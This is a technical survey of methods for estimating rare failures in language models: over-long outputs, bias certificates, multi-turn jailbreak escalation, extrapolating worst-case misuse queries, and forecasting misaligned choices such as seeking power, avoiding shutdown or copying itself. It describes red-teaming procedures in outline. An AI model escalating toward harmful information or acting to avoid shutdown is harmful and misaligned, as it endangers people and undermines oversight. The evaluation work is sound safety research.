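An estimate from RARETRAP is useful only if the prompt distribution is meaningful. It also assumes that milder cases lead to severe ones by small steps, and this assumption can fail without any visible sign.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 prompts causes a 20,000-token answer, and the search can reach these prompts through similar prompts with fairly long answers. Another 2 in 10,000 contain a string that makes the model generate text without stopping, but any small change to such a prompt produces a short answer. The true failure rate is 3 in 10,000. There is an 82% chance that the first 1,000 prompts include none with the string. In that case, the search can't reach the string, because every path to it passes through prompts with short answers, which the threshold rejects. The estimate is then about 1 in 10,000, a third of the true rate.

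In the other 18% of runs, the starting prompts include one with the string. That prompt survives every cut and multiplies, and the estimate is about 1 in 1,000 or higher. The errors roughly cancel over many runs, but an evaluator usually has only one or a few. If the string appeared in one prompt in ten million, a run would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of having it among the starting prompts.

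Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can miss violations confined to a set of inputs less probable than a preset floor, because it stops and returns zero once its estimate falls below that floor.

In Eshra and colleagues' runs, severity rose abruptly. For Qwen3-14B with its own embeddings, the thresholds went from 440 tokens to 645 and then to 20,000. A search can still work across such a jump if it lands beyond it often enough. This one did, because about a third of the prompts past 645 tokens ran all the way to the limit.

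The search on the same model stalled when each prompt was generated from 100 random numbers instead of 200. Its threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two levels, and the results table gives no probability for this run. Eshra and colleagues warn that tied scores can bias the estimate, because the algorithm assumes that exactly a tenth of the sample passes each threshold.

### What RARETRAP measured

RARETRAP produced an estimate in all 40 main evaluations of ten open-weight models. In 16 of them, the failure was so common that 200 random prompts were enough to estimate its rate. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the rate of over-long answers ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Repetition rates across all the surrogates ranged from 0.04% to 100%.

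Eshra and colleagues also tested two frontier models for over-long answers. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of prompts. In nearly all of these cases, hidden reasoning used the whole budget before the model wrote any visible text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, reached the same length on about 0.03% of prompts. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, so the 0.03% figure describes the model and filter together. Both models sampled their answers at random, so their estimates also reflect randomness in the sampling.

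Changing the surrogate changed the estimates by up to a factor of about 59.

| Model tested | Over-long answers, its own embeddings | Over-long answers, Qwen3-0.6B embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

The formula that turns random numbers into embeddings also affects the results. With Nemotron-Nano-9B's own embeddings, the answers to at least half of 100 test prompts reached the length limit. When Eshra and colleagues replaced the formula with a plain random projection that ignores how the embeddings are spread, 95% of the answers stayed below about 850 tokens. Real use gives no reason to prefer either formula.

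These differences arise because each surrogate and formula defines a different reference distribution, not because of errors in estimating a single underlying rate. Eshra and colleagues call their probabilities "controlled reference measures" and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

The estimates also contain ordinary error. Eshra and colleagues compared the average of five runs with direct sampling in four configurations, and all four averages fell within the 95% confidence intervals. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they checked this way. Single runs can be less accurate. When they raised the length limit for Qwen3-14B from 20,000 to 32,768 tokens, the estimate rose from 0.39% to 0.76%. Every answer that reaches the higher limit also passes the lower one, so the true rate can't have risen, and the increase must come from sampling error or a new draw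 of the random matrices.

### Certificates over prompts and conversations

When failures are common enough to count, the evaluator can sample prompts directly from the artificial distribution and compute a confidence interval, usually the Clopper–Pearson interval. Several research groups call the result a certificate. The Clopper–Pearson interval comes from the same binomial calculation as the zero-failure limit that the 3/n rule approximates.

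Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, certify how often a model treats demographic groups alike. They start with a fixed set of prompts that differ only in the group mentioned, put the same random prefix in front of each, and use a bias detector to compare the answers. The prefixes are random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training), or slightly altered jailbreaks. The result is an interval for the probability that a randomly drawn prefix leaves the answers unbiased. It doesn't account for other starting prompts, mistakes by the detector, or how often real users write anything similar.

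Chaudhary and colleagues say that their certificates describe average behavior, not the worst case. The difference can be large when prefixes are drawn at random. Random sampling gives every possible jailbreak of the chosen length some probability, including undiscovered ones. But with a 50,000-token vocabulary and a ten-token prefix, the probability of drawing any particular prefix is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. A certificate based on a few hundred draws can therefore be correct without providing any information about how the model responds to that prefix.

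In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to conversations. For each harmful goal, such as making a particular poison, they had language models write related but milder questions and kept 100. They linked questions of similar meaning in a graph, then generated conversations using several random procedures. One picks questions independently and sometimes adds a jailbreak. Another follows links in the graph. An adaptive procedure favors questions closer to the harmful goal after the tested model answers and milder ones after it refuses.

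For each goal and procedure, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether any answer revealed the harmful information. The table gives the median 95% interval over 40 cybercrime goals. Each interval estimates the chance that a random conversation from that procedure contains such an answer. It doesn't account for the judge's errors, conversations built from other questions, or how often people have such conversations.

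| Model | Independent questions, some with a jailbreak | Path through the graph | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 32–61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 39–68% |
| Mistral-Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 57–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% |

Fifty conversations are enough to show that DeepSeek-R1 often fails, but too few to show that Nova Premier rarely does. Even with no failures, the interval extends to 7%, and only more conversations would lower that limit. *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds on a model's behavior for each sampled prompt instead of relying on one random answer, but its conclusions about the whole distribution still depend on a sample of 300 prompts per task. That sample was large enough to show that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts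 in its privacy test were risky for each of five models.

### Rare mistakes in school arithmetic

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) aimed to measure much lower failure rates in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. They took nine templates for school math problems and generated about 100,000 equally likely versions of each by changing the names and numbers. A failure is a wrong majority vote among several randomly sampled answers, so the failure rate depends on both the random choice of version and the random sampling of answers. The correct answer is known in advance, which removes most of the doubt about whether answers are graded correctly.

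In a problem about colored juggling balls, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures at low reasoning effort involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues used this kind of clustering to build a search distribution. They sampled problems, made the names and numbers that appeared in failures more likely, and repeated this ten times. They then estimated the failure rate by importance sampling.

They also protected the estimate against failures that this process had overlooked by drawing a share of the problems from the original uniform distribution. With a share of 10%, no importance weight can exceed 10. A million draws then include about 100,000 uniform ones, which gives a 95% chance of drawing at least one failure from any group with a total probability above about 3 in 100,000. This protection covers only versions of the template, because a differently worded problem has no chance of being drawn.

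In the best case, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many problems as the search to get an equally narrow 99% interval. Many other gains were between 1.5 and 10 times, and there was almost no gain on a template with more widely spread failures. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Kim and colleagues reported only settings in which 98 to 100 of 100 repeated intervals contained the true rate, which they had found from a billion uniform draws on stored answers. In a new evaluation, the evaluator wouldn't know the true rate and couldn't choose settings this way.

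The intervals cover majority votes on one template, so they don't apply to other problems or to users who ask only once. Kim and colleagues say the method may work less well for single answers, whose errors are more scattered.

### Whether an artificial distribution allows fair comparison

Eshra and colleagues argue that a fixed surrogate still gives all models the same test. If two models answer prompts from the same distribution and one fails ten times as often, the difference must come from the models. They add that a well-aligned model should rarely fail under any such distribution. The argument is sound for the distribution tested, but a buyer choosing between models for real use also needs the ranking to hold under other distributions.

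Wang and colleagues' results support this fairly well. In the cybercrime table, the six models rank in the same order under the first two procedures, and only DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large switch positions under the adaptive one. But all the procedures draw on the same questions. The adaptive procedure also doesn't give every model quite the same test, since a model that refuses more gets milder questions.

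In the RARETRAP results, the ranking of two models depends less on the prompt distribution than the size of the gap between them does. With Qwen3-0.6B embeddings, Qwen3.8-27B gave over-long answers 55 times as often as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, but only 13 times as often with embeddings from another small Qwen model. Prompt length also changes the gap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B failed about 14 times as often as Qwen3-14B on 20-token prompts and about 300 times as often on 80-token prompts.

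A larger change of surrogate might reverse some rankings. Mistral-7B gave over-long answers about ten times as often as Nemotron-Nano-9B on prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B. Nemotron failed 54.5% of the time on prompts built from its own embeddings, so Mistral would have to fail more often than that on the same prompts for the ranking to hold. Eshra and colleagues did not run that comparison.

In Kim and colleagues' data, the ranking of two models reverses between prompt templates. With 16 votes per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 2.4 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B on one template. On another, it had no failures, while GPT-OSS-20B had enough for a precise estimate of its failure rate. Both templates are school arithmetic, and both comparisons are fair. If an evaluator had tested only one template, the model they judged more reliable would have depended on which template they used.

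Eshra and colleagues suggest training a model on the prompts that RARETRAP finds, then measuring the same failure again with the same distribution. A lower rate would show that the training worked on those kinds of prompts. Testing whether it helped on other prompts requires a distribution not used in the training, and they leave that test for future work.

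## Forecasting the worst query from a small sample

A test of 1,000 queries can't show directly how a model will respond to the most dangerous of the next 100,000. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, forecast this by extrapolating from the test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

### Why the tail might be a straight line

Let p be a query's elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues give each query the score

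ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can take any value. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, 0.37 for 50%, and 4.60 for 99%. Any forecast score therefore converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

The case for extrapolating these scores comes from extreme value theory. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, follows one of three families of distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel family, whose cumulative distribution is

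F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. For large x, the inner exponential is a small number ε, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The chance S(x) of exceeding x is therefore about exp(−(x − μ)/β), which gives

log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β.

This is a straight line in x. If the maximum of many scores behaves this way, the far tail of the individual scores does too.

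The theorem doesn't single out the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues chose it by analogy with training, where a model's loss (the average −log p of the correct text) tends to fall as a power of the computation used. Keeping the worst of n queries is also a weak kind of optimization, so −log p for the worst query might fall as a power of n. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't prove that the line holds. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, add that even for a normal distribution, whose maxima approach the Gumbel family, log S is curved in the tail at any finite sample size.

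### The forecast and a misprint

Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q) = 1/n. If the line has slope a and intercept b, then

log(1/n) = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. They treat the i-th highest of m scores as the score that about i in m queries exceed. The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q)).

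Suppose that −log p is 10 for the top 1 in 100 queries and 5 for the top 1 in 1,000. It halves when queries become ten times rarer, and along the line it halves again with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Rarity of the query | −log p | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.0045% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.67% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 | 8.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% | Forecast |

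The worst of 1,000 test queries produces failures in less than 1% of answers, but the worst of 100,000 is expected to produce them in more than 25%.

The formula printed in the paper is Q = −(log n − b)/a, which has the wrong sign on b. In this example, a is about −3.32 and b about −12.25. At 1 in 100,000, the derived formula gives Q = −0.22, which corresponds to the 29% in the table, while the printed one gives Q = 7.15, or 99.9%. The printed formula is evidently a misprint, because it also gives 99% for the top 1 in 100, where the test measured 0.0045%. Schwarzer and Niekum use the correct sign.

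### A cluster that the test misses

Now suppose that 1 in 10,000 queries belongs to a separate cluster, such as a particular jailbreak, on which the model fails 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none of them ((1 − 1/10,000)^1,000). In that case, the results look the same as those of a model without the cluster, and the forecast is still 29%.

In real use, 100,000 queries contain about ten from the cluster, so the worst query fails at least 90% of the time. If every query gets one answer and the line holds outside the cluster, the rest of the tail produces about four failures on average, and the cluster adds nine.

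In the other 10% of tests, at least one cluster query appears. If only one appears, and the next nine scores lie on the original line, the refitted line is much flatter and the forecast for 100,000 queries rises from 29% to almost 100%. A test of 30,000 queries would have a 95% chance of including at least one cluster query.

Schwarzer and Niekum give the general formula. If a cluster makes up a share ε of queries, the chance that m test queries miss it and N real ones contain it is

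(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

For a test of 1,000 queries and a deployment of 100,000, the chance that the test misses a cluster and deployment hits it is above 50% for any cluster whose share of queries is between about 1 in 140,000 and 1 in 1,500. Fitting the line differently cannot fix this, because the test scores contain no information about a cluster the test missed.

### Forecasts of misuse

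Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each chemical or topic, they generated 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing. They removed queries that already contained a key word of the answer.

Measuring p by sampling answers takes a lot of compute, so most experiments instead used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. A single pass through the model gives this probability exactly, but it doesn't count other wordings of the same information. Some forecasts used only the probability of the key word given the start of the sentence, which applies to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer.

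The researchers split the queries into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and repeated this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores and calculated its expected maximum, which they call the log-normal method. This method predicts the most dangerous queries from the typical ones, while the straight-line fit uses only the ten highest scores.

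The table gives average errors in the base-10 logarithm, where an error of 1 means a factor of ten. It includes the forecasts of misaligned actions described below.

| What they forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst query | 1.7 (a factor of 47) | 2.4 (a factor of 235) |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.80 (6) | 3.7 (4,500) |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 (19) | 2.5 (330) |
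| Misaligned actions: worst system prompt | 0.06 (1.1) | 0.12 (1.3) |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 (11) | 4.1 (12,500) |

The straight-line method was clearly better on misuse, but some of its forecasts were still far off. Its forecast of the worst query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 2,500. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average log error by 0.68 for the straight-line method but by only 0.08 for the log-normal method.

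Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. That percentage comes from fewer forecasts, because 100,000 queries per topic allow only one split of that size for each model.

For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the log-normal method's 72%, usually by a larger margin. An unbiased method's forecasts would be too low about half the time.

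Forecasts of how many queries exceed a threshold depend a lot on luck in choosing the test set. When Jones and colleagues drew 1,000 random test sets for each topic and averaged the forecasts, the log error fell from 0.80 to 0.38, but a developer with only one test set can't average this way.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku measured how many of 100 to 500 sampled answers to each query contained the key word anywhere. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, though an answer can contain the key word without giving useful instructions. Forecasts for the worst query had an average log error of 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming instead that the worst deployment query would match the worst test query gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. These deployments had at most 10,000 queries, so the extrapolation was shorter.

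The forecast was above 50% in 75% of the cases where the worst probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment. That figure covers only those cases, so it doesn't measure how often the method raises false alarms.

### Forecasts of misaligned actions

The second set of experiments involved no attacker. Developers often adapt a model to a job with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's messages. Some of these prompts may accidentally make bad behavior more likely. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as medicine and sales. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the misaligned option.

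The log errors for the worst system prompt are tiny partly because the probabilities are large. A forecast of 50% when the true probability is 90% has a log error of only 0.26. In the harder and more useful cases, where no test prompt reached 50%, the average log error was 0.19 for the straight line and 0.28 for the log-normal method. The straight line's advantage was much smaller here than in the misuse forecasts. When Jones and colleagues combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. They also warn that answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect what the model does in open-ended work.

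A forecast can help rank options even when the value it predicts is wrong. Jones and colleagues used the method to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for generating red-teaming queries on a fixed budget. The method picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often better. It was right 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

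### What the experiments held fixed

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that adversaries don't adapt their queries to the model. Their experiments satisfy both assumptions because one model wrote all the queries for a topic from the same instructions before anyone tried them. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the line extends to a larger sample of the same kind. A person who rewords a request after each refusal violates the second assumption, because the distribution of their queries depends on the model's answers.

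The deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries. This is only slightly further on a logarithmic plot, but the added range includes all the clusters too rare to appear in 100,000 queries.

Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed sentence, by sampling from a model steered toward harm. They had the language model Grok-3 paraphrase each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without jailbreaks. Wording greatly affected the estimates. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, and the worst paraphrase raised it to 1.5 in 1,000.

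They then divided the 7,725 paraphrases at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% standing in for deployment. Let F(τ) be the share of evaluation queries whose failure probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is then

1 − F(τ)^n.

The forecasts closely matched the results on the other 70% at several thresholds. The formula uses the observed distribution and doesn't fit a tail, although Angell and colleagues present this as an application of extreme value theory. The formula gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the highest value in the evaluation set, so it can't forecast a query worse than all those tested.

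The random split also makes the test easy. Each request has 25 paraphrases, and on average seven or eight of them are in the evaluation set. The chance that a given request has none there is about 0.7^25, or 1 in 7,500, so the evaluation set almost certainly includes at least one paraphrase of each of the 309 requests. The "unseen" queries are therefore new wordings, from the same paraphraser, of requests that the evaluator has already tested. A test of distribution shift would keep all versions of some requests out of the evaluation set, or take the new wordings from real users.

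The comparison can't reveal a shared error in the failure probabilities either, because both sets use the same estimator and judge. Better estimates of p would still help the straight-line method, which uses only ten. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise proposes using its own estimates as inputs to the forecast.

### Later tests of the straight line

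Schwarzer and Niekum studied the sources of the method's errors, one of which is chance in which queries enter the test. The line places the highest of 1,000 scores at the 1-in-1,000 level, but the top score is rarer than that by a factor of about 1.8, averaged on a logarithmic scale, so forecasts tend to be too high. With 44 test queries, 891 deployment queries and a perfectly straight tail, the average forecast matches the expected worst score of a deployment about 2.7 times as large. This bias may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

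The forecast is too low if scores in the tail rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off. Missing a cluster always lowers the forecast relative to the truth.

To see which errors dominate on natural prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum used messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They counted an answer as a failure if it began with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For each deployment size, they drew a random set of 44 test prompts 200 times. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the median forecast was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, with no consistent trend as models grew.

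These factors are somewhat selective, since a fixed deployment size would give smaller factors for most models. A test set of 44 is also small compared with the 100 to 1,000 queries that Jones and colleagues used. For a closely related score on the smallest Qwen3 model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000, with each deployment ten times the size of the test. The natural data therefore don't support a general rule that the method errs on either the safe or the unsafe side.

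Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that a small difference between test and deployment queries can cause an arbitrarily large forecast error. In their construction, the deployment distribution moves 2/N of the probability to much higher scores, where N is the number of deployment queries. For large N, the two distributions are nearly identical by two standard measures of distance, but their worst scores can differ by any chosen amount. A forecast can therefore be badly wrong even when the test queries resemble real traffic overall.

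A limit on the tail itself would help more. If high scores are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test distribution, the evaluator can forecast for ρN queries instead of N. Like Bishop and Povyakalo's similar correction for neglected classes of demand, this requires knowing the ratio. The adjusted forecast could still be too low, because the ordinary forecasting errors remain.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

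Since the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. At each training step, they randomly split a set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the top test scores, and measure how far the highest deployment scores fall from it. They then adjust the model to reduce that error. Because a model could become more predictable by failing on every task, their main method blocks the part of each update that would raise a task's risk score. A further penalty discourages other changes in behavior.

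In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimized against the model, so a test set of 44 usually contained none while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, or the error itself by a factor of about 8. Training directly against leaks and correcting the forecasts afterwards each cut the squared error by less than a factor of 6.

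In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without hitting traps, which appeared in only 0.15% of layouts. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training for higher reward. With an added correction to the forecasts, it fell by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

The password result doesn't show that the tail became straighter, because training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. If training squeezes the log-probabilities closer together, forecast errors shrink too, even if the tail keeps its shape. When Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for this squeezing in a harder version of the game, the main method's apparent gain turned into a loss.

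They therefore tested a gentler method that limits both the fall in risk and the squeezing. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and by a factor of 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts, and most of the gain remained after the adjustment. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out WildChat task sets.

Forecasts improved in all twelve of Schwarzer and Niekum's first training runs on WildChat, but the models had collapsed. With reasoning turned off, the models' most likely opening to any reply was a pair of asterisks, which isn't an offensive word and so never counted as a failure. The penalty for changing the model missed this because it applied to a different position in the output. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for the method.

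Training can lower the scores of a rare cluster only if it generalizes to that cluster. The held-out passwords and layouts contained the same kinds of rare task as the training sets, so the experiments didn't test unfamiliar kinds of failure. The method also requires scores for a deployment-sized set of training tasks. It is most useful to a developer who will later make many forecasts from small tests of similar tasks.

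Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. This would reduce the mismatch between test and deployment, but it can't reveal a cluster before someone sends a query from it. In the earlier example, it takes about 30,000 real queries to have a 95% chance of encountering the 1-in-10,000 cluster, and over that many queries the cluster would cause 2.7 failures on average.

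## Testing importance sampling on events of known probability

Extrapolation forecasts failures that never occurred in testing. Importance sampling instead draws from a search distribution in which failures are common, then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution. Several research groups use it to estimate the elicitation probability of a single prompt, where the only randomness is in how the model samples its answer.

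### The estimator

Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that the search gives it. Let Φ(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is μ = Σ p(y)Φ(y). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) gives

μ = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · Φ(y).

This is an average over answers from the search distribution, so N draws from it give the estimate

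μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(yᵢ)Φ(yᵢ), where w(y) = p(y)/q(y) is the importance weight.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, if q(y) is above zero for every failure the model can produce. Most searches meet this condition automatically, because a language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible answer some probability. The condition therefore offers little protection against an inaccurate estimate.

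The ideal search distribution produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original model: q*(y) = p(y)Φ(y)/μ. Every weight then equals μ, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this distribution without already knowing μ, but it shows that a good search must produce failures often and make all of them more likely by about the same factor.

The variance of the estimate reflects both requirements. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write it as

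Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of the search's draws that fail. The first term measures how scarce failures are in the search, and is 99 if 1% of draws fail and 1 if half do. The second term measures how uneven the weights are. If q_F is the search's distribution among failures, then χ² = Σ q*(y)²/q_F(y) − 1, which is zero when the search draws failures in their original proportions.

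It is hard to keep the weights even when sampling from language models, because an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If the original model gives each token of a 50-token answer 1.1 times the probability that the search distribution does, the weight is 1.1^50, or about 117.

### A search that finds the wrong failures

Suppose a model can fail in two ways, A and B, on some prompt. It produces A with probability 1 in a million and B with probability 9 in a million, so the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. The search produces A in half of its draws but B in only one in ten million. Each A therefore has a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002, and each B has a weight of 0.000009/0.0000001 = 90.

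A batch of 1,000 draws contains about 500 A's and almost always no B's. The estimate is then 500 × 0.000002/1,000, or 1 in a million, with a standard error of about 3%. It is ten times too low. About one batch in 10,000 contains a B, and that batch gives an estimate of about 90/1,000, or 9%, which is 9,000 times too high. The average over all batches is still correct:

0.9999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.09 ≈ 0.00001.

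This doesn't help an evaluator who runs only one batch. The table compares a typical batch from this lopsided search with a typical batch from a search that keeps the right proportions.

| | Lopsided search | Proportionate search |
|---|---|---|
| Share of draws that are A | 50% | 5% |
| Share of draws that are B | 1 in 10 million | 45% |
| Failures among 1,000 draws | About 500 | About 500 |
| Weights of those failures | All equal | All equal |
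| Standard error computed from the batch | 3% | 3% |
| Estimate | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |

An evaluator who didn't know about B would have no reason to trust one batch less than the other. Direct sampling with 1,000 draws would also miss B 99% of the time, but the evaluator would usually see no failures and report an upper limit of 0.3%, whereas the lopsided search gives a precise but wrong estimate.

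The variance formula does show the problem, because it uses the true probabilities. Half of the search's draws are failures, so the scarcity term is only 1, but the term for uneven weights is about 8.1 million. The true standard error for a batch of 1,000 is therefore about 90 times the failure probability. For direct sampling, the two terms add up to only about 100,000, so by this measure the search is 81 times less efficient than direct sampling.

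### Why the diagnostics look healthy

Effective sample size is a common check on weighted samples. It is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals the number of samples if all weights are the same and falls toward 1 if a single weight dominates. In the usual lopsided batch, the 500 failures have an effective sample size of 500, the highest possible value. In the rare batch with a B, it drops to about 1. The check therefore approves the batches that missed B and rejects the only kind that found it.

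As the sample grows, the effective sample size of the failures divided by their number approaches 1/(1 + χ²), a connection that *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes as well known. For the lopsided search, the limit of this ratio is about 1 in 4 million, but in a typical batch it is 1. A variant of the effective sample size in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) uses logarithms instead of squares, but it also depends only on the observed weights, so it would still be 500 here. Checking that the weights of all draws, including harmless ones, average about 1 doesn't help either, because missing B lowers that average by only 9 in a million.

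Yang and colleagues show the problem in a toy example where the search concentrates on one side of the failure region. Most batches contained no samples from the other side, and those batches gave estimates of χ² far below its true value. The estimate is least reliable when coverage is worst, because the search rarely draws the failures that contribute most to χ².

They also estimated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, in the direction that averages over the search's failures. Those estimates stayed close to the true value, so the divergence is useful as a penalty during training. But evaluators can't use it to detect a missing region in practice, because computing it requires μ. In the two-failure example, an evaluator who used the batch's estimate of μ would get a divergence of zero.

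The estimated variance has a more general flaw, which Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, whatever the problem, but some problems need far more samples than that for an accurate estimate. The guaranteed sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem shows a flaw in principle. They also give a practical example based on the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, where they sample with a fair coin to estimate an average for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small up to a million samples, even where the actual error was large.

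Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a different check, which divides the largest weight by the sum of all weights and averages this ratio over repeated batches. They propose accepting the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. For the failures in the lopsided batches, the average is about 0.002, so the search passes the check. They acknowledge this weakness with their own example, in which a single outcome has half of the probability but the search draws it only once in N tries. The check passes long before N samples, while the estimate is still about half the true value.

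### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the number of draws needed to estimate a rare probability is roughly exp(D), where

D = Σ q*(y) log(q*(y)/q(y))

is the KL divergence of the search distribution from the ideal one. For the ideal search, D is zero and one draw is enough. For direct sampling, D is log(1/μ), which gives 1/μ draws, or 100,000 in the example. Because the requirement grows exponentially, each additional 2.3 units of divergence multiplies the number of draws by ten.

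The lopsided search has a divergence of about 14.25, so the rule gives about 1.5 million draws. That is too few, because a batch of that size would still miss B 86% of the time. The rule is accurate when the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average, but here they fall into two widely separated groups.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that covers such cases. It uses the ratio of a failure's weight to μ. In the limit of ever harder problems, the estimate converges to the right value if and only if the number of draws becomes much larger than this ratio for nearly all failures drawn at random from the original model. In the example, nine in ten of those failures are B's, with a ratio of 90/0.00001, or 9 million, so the search needs far more than 9 million draws. The paper also proves that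 a search close to the ideal one must produce failures often. The example shows that a search can produce failures often without being close to the ideal one.

Both results help explain why a search fails, but an evaluator can't readily use either to choose a sample size, because computing the required size takes detailed knowledge of the failures the evaluator is trying to find. Chatterjee and Diaconis make this point about their own rule.

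### Mixing in the original model

A defensive mixture takes some of its draws from the original model, much as Kim and colleagues drew some of their arithmetic problems from the original uniform distribution. If 10% of the draws come from the original model, no weight can exceed 10, so the variance is at most about ten times that of direct sampling, however bad the search distribution is.

In the two-failure example, the mixture raises the chance of drawing a B from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in a million. About 0.1% of batches of 1,000 then contain a B, and the rest still give an estimate of about 1 in a million. When a B appears, its weight is about 9 instead of 90, so the estimate is about 900 times too high instead of 9,000 times.

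The mixture limits the damage from a missed region but doesn't make the region much easier to find. A 95% chance of drawing at least one B requires about 3 million draws from the mixture, compared with 30 million from the search distribution alone and 330,000 from the original model.

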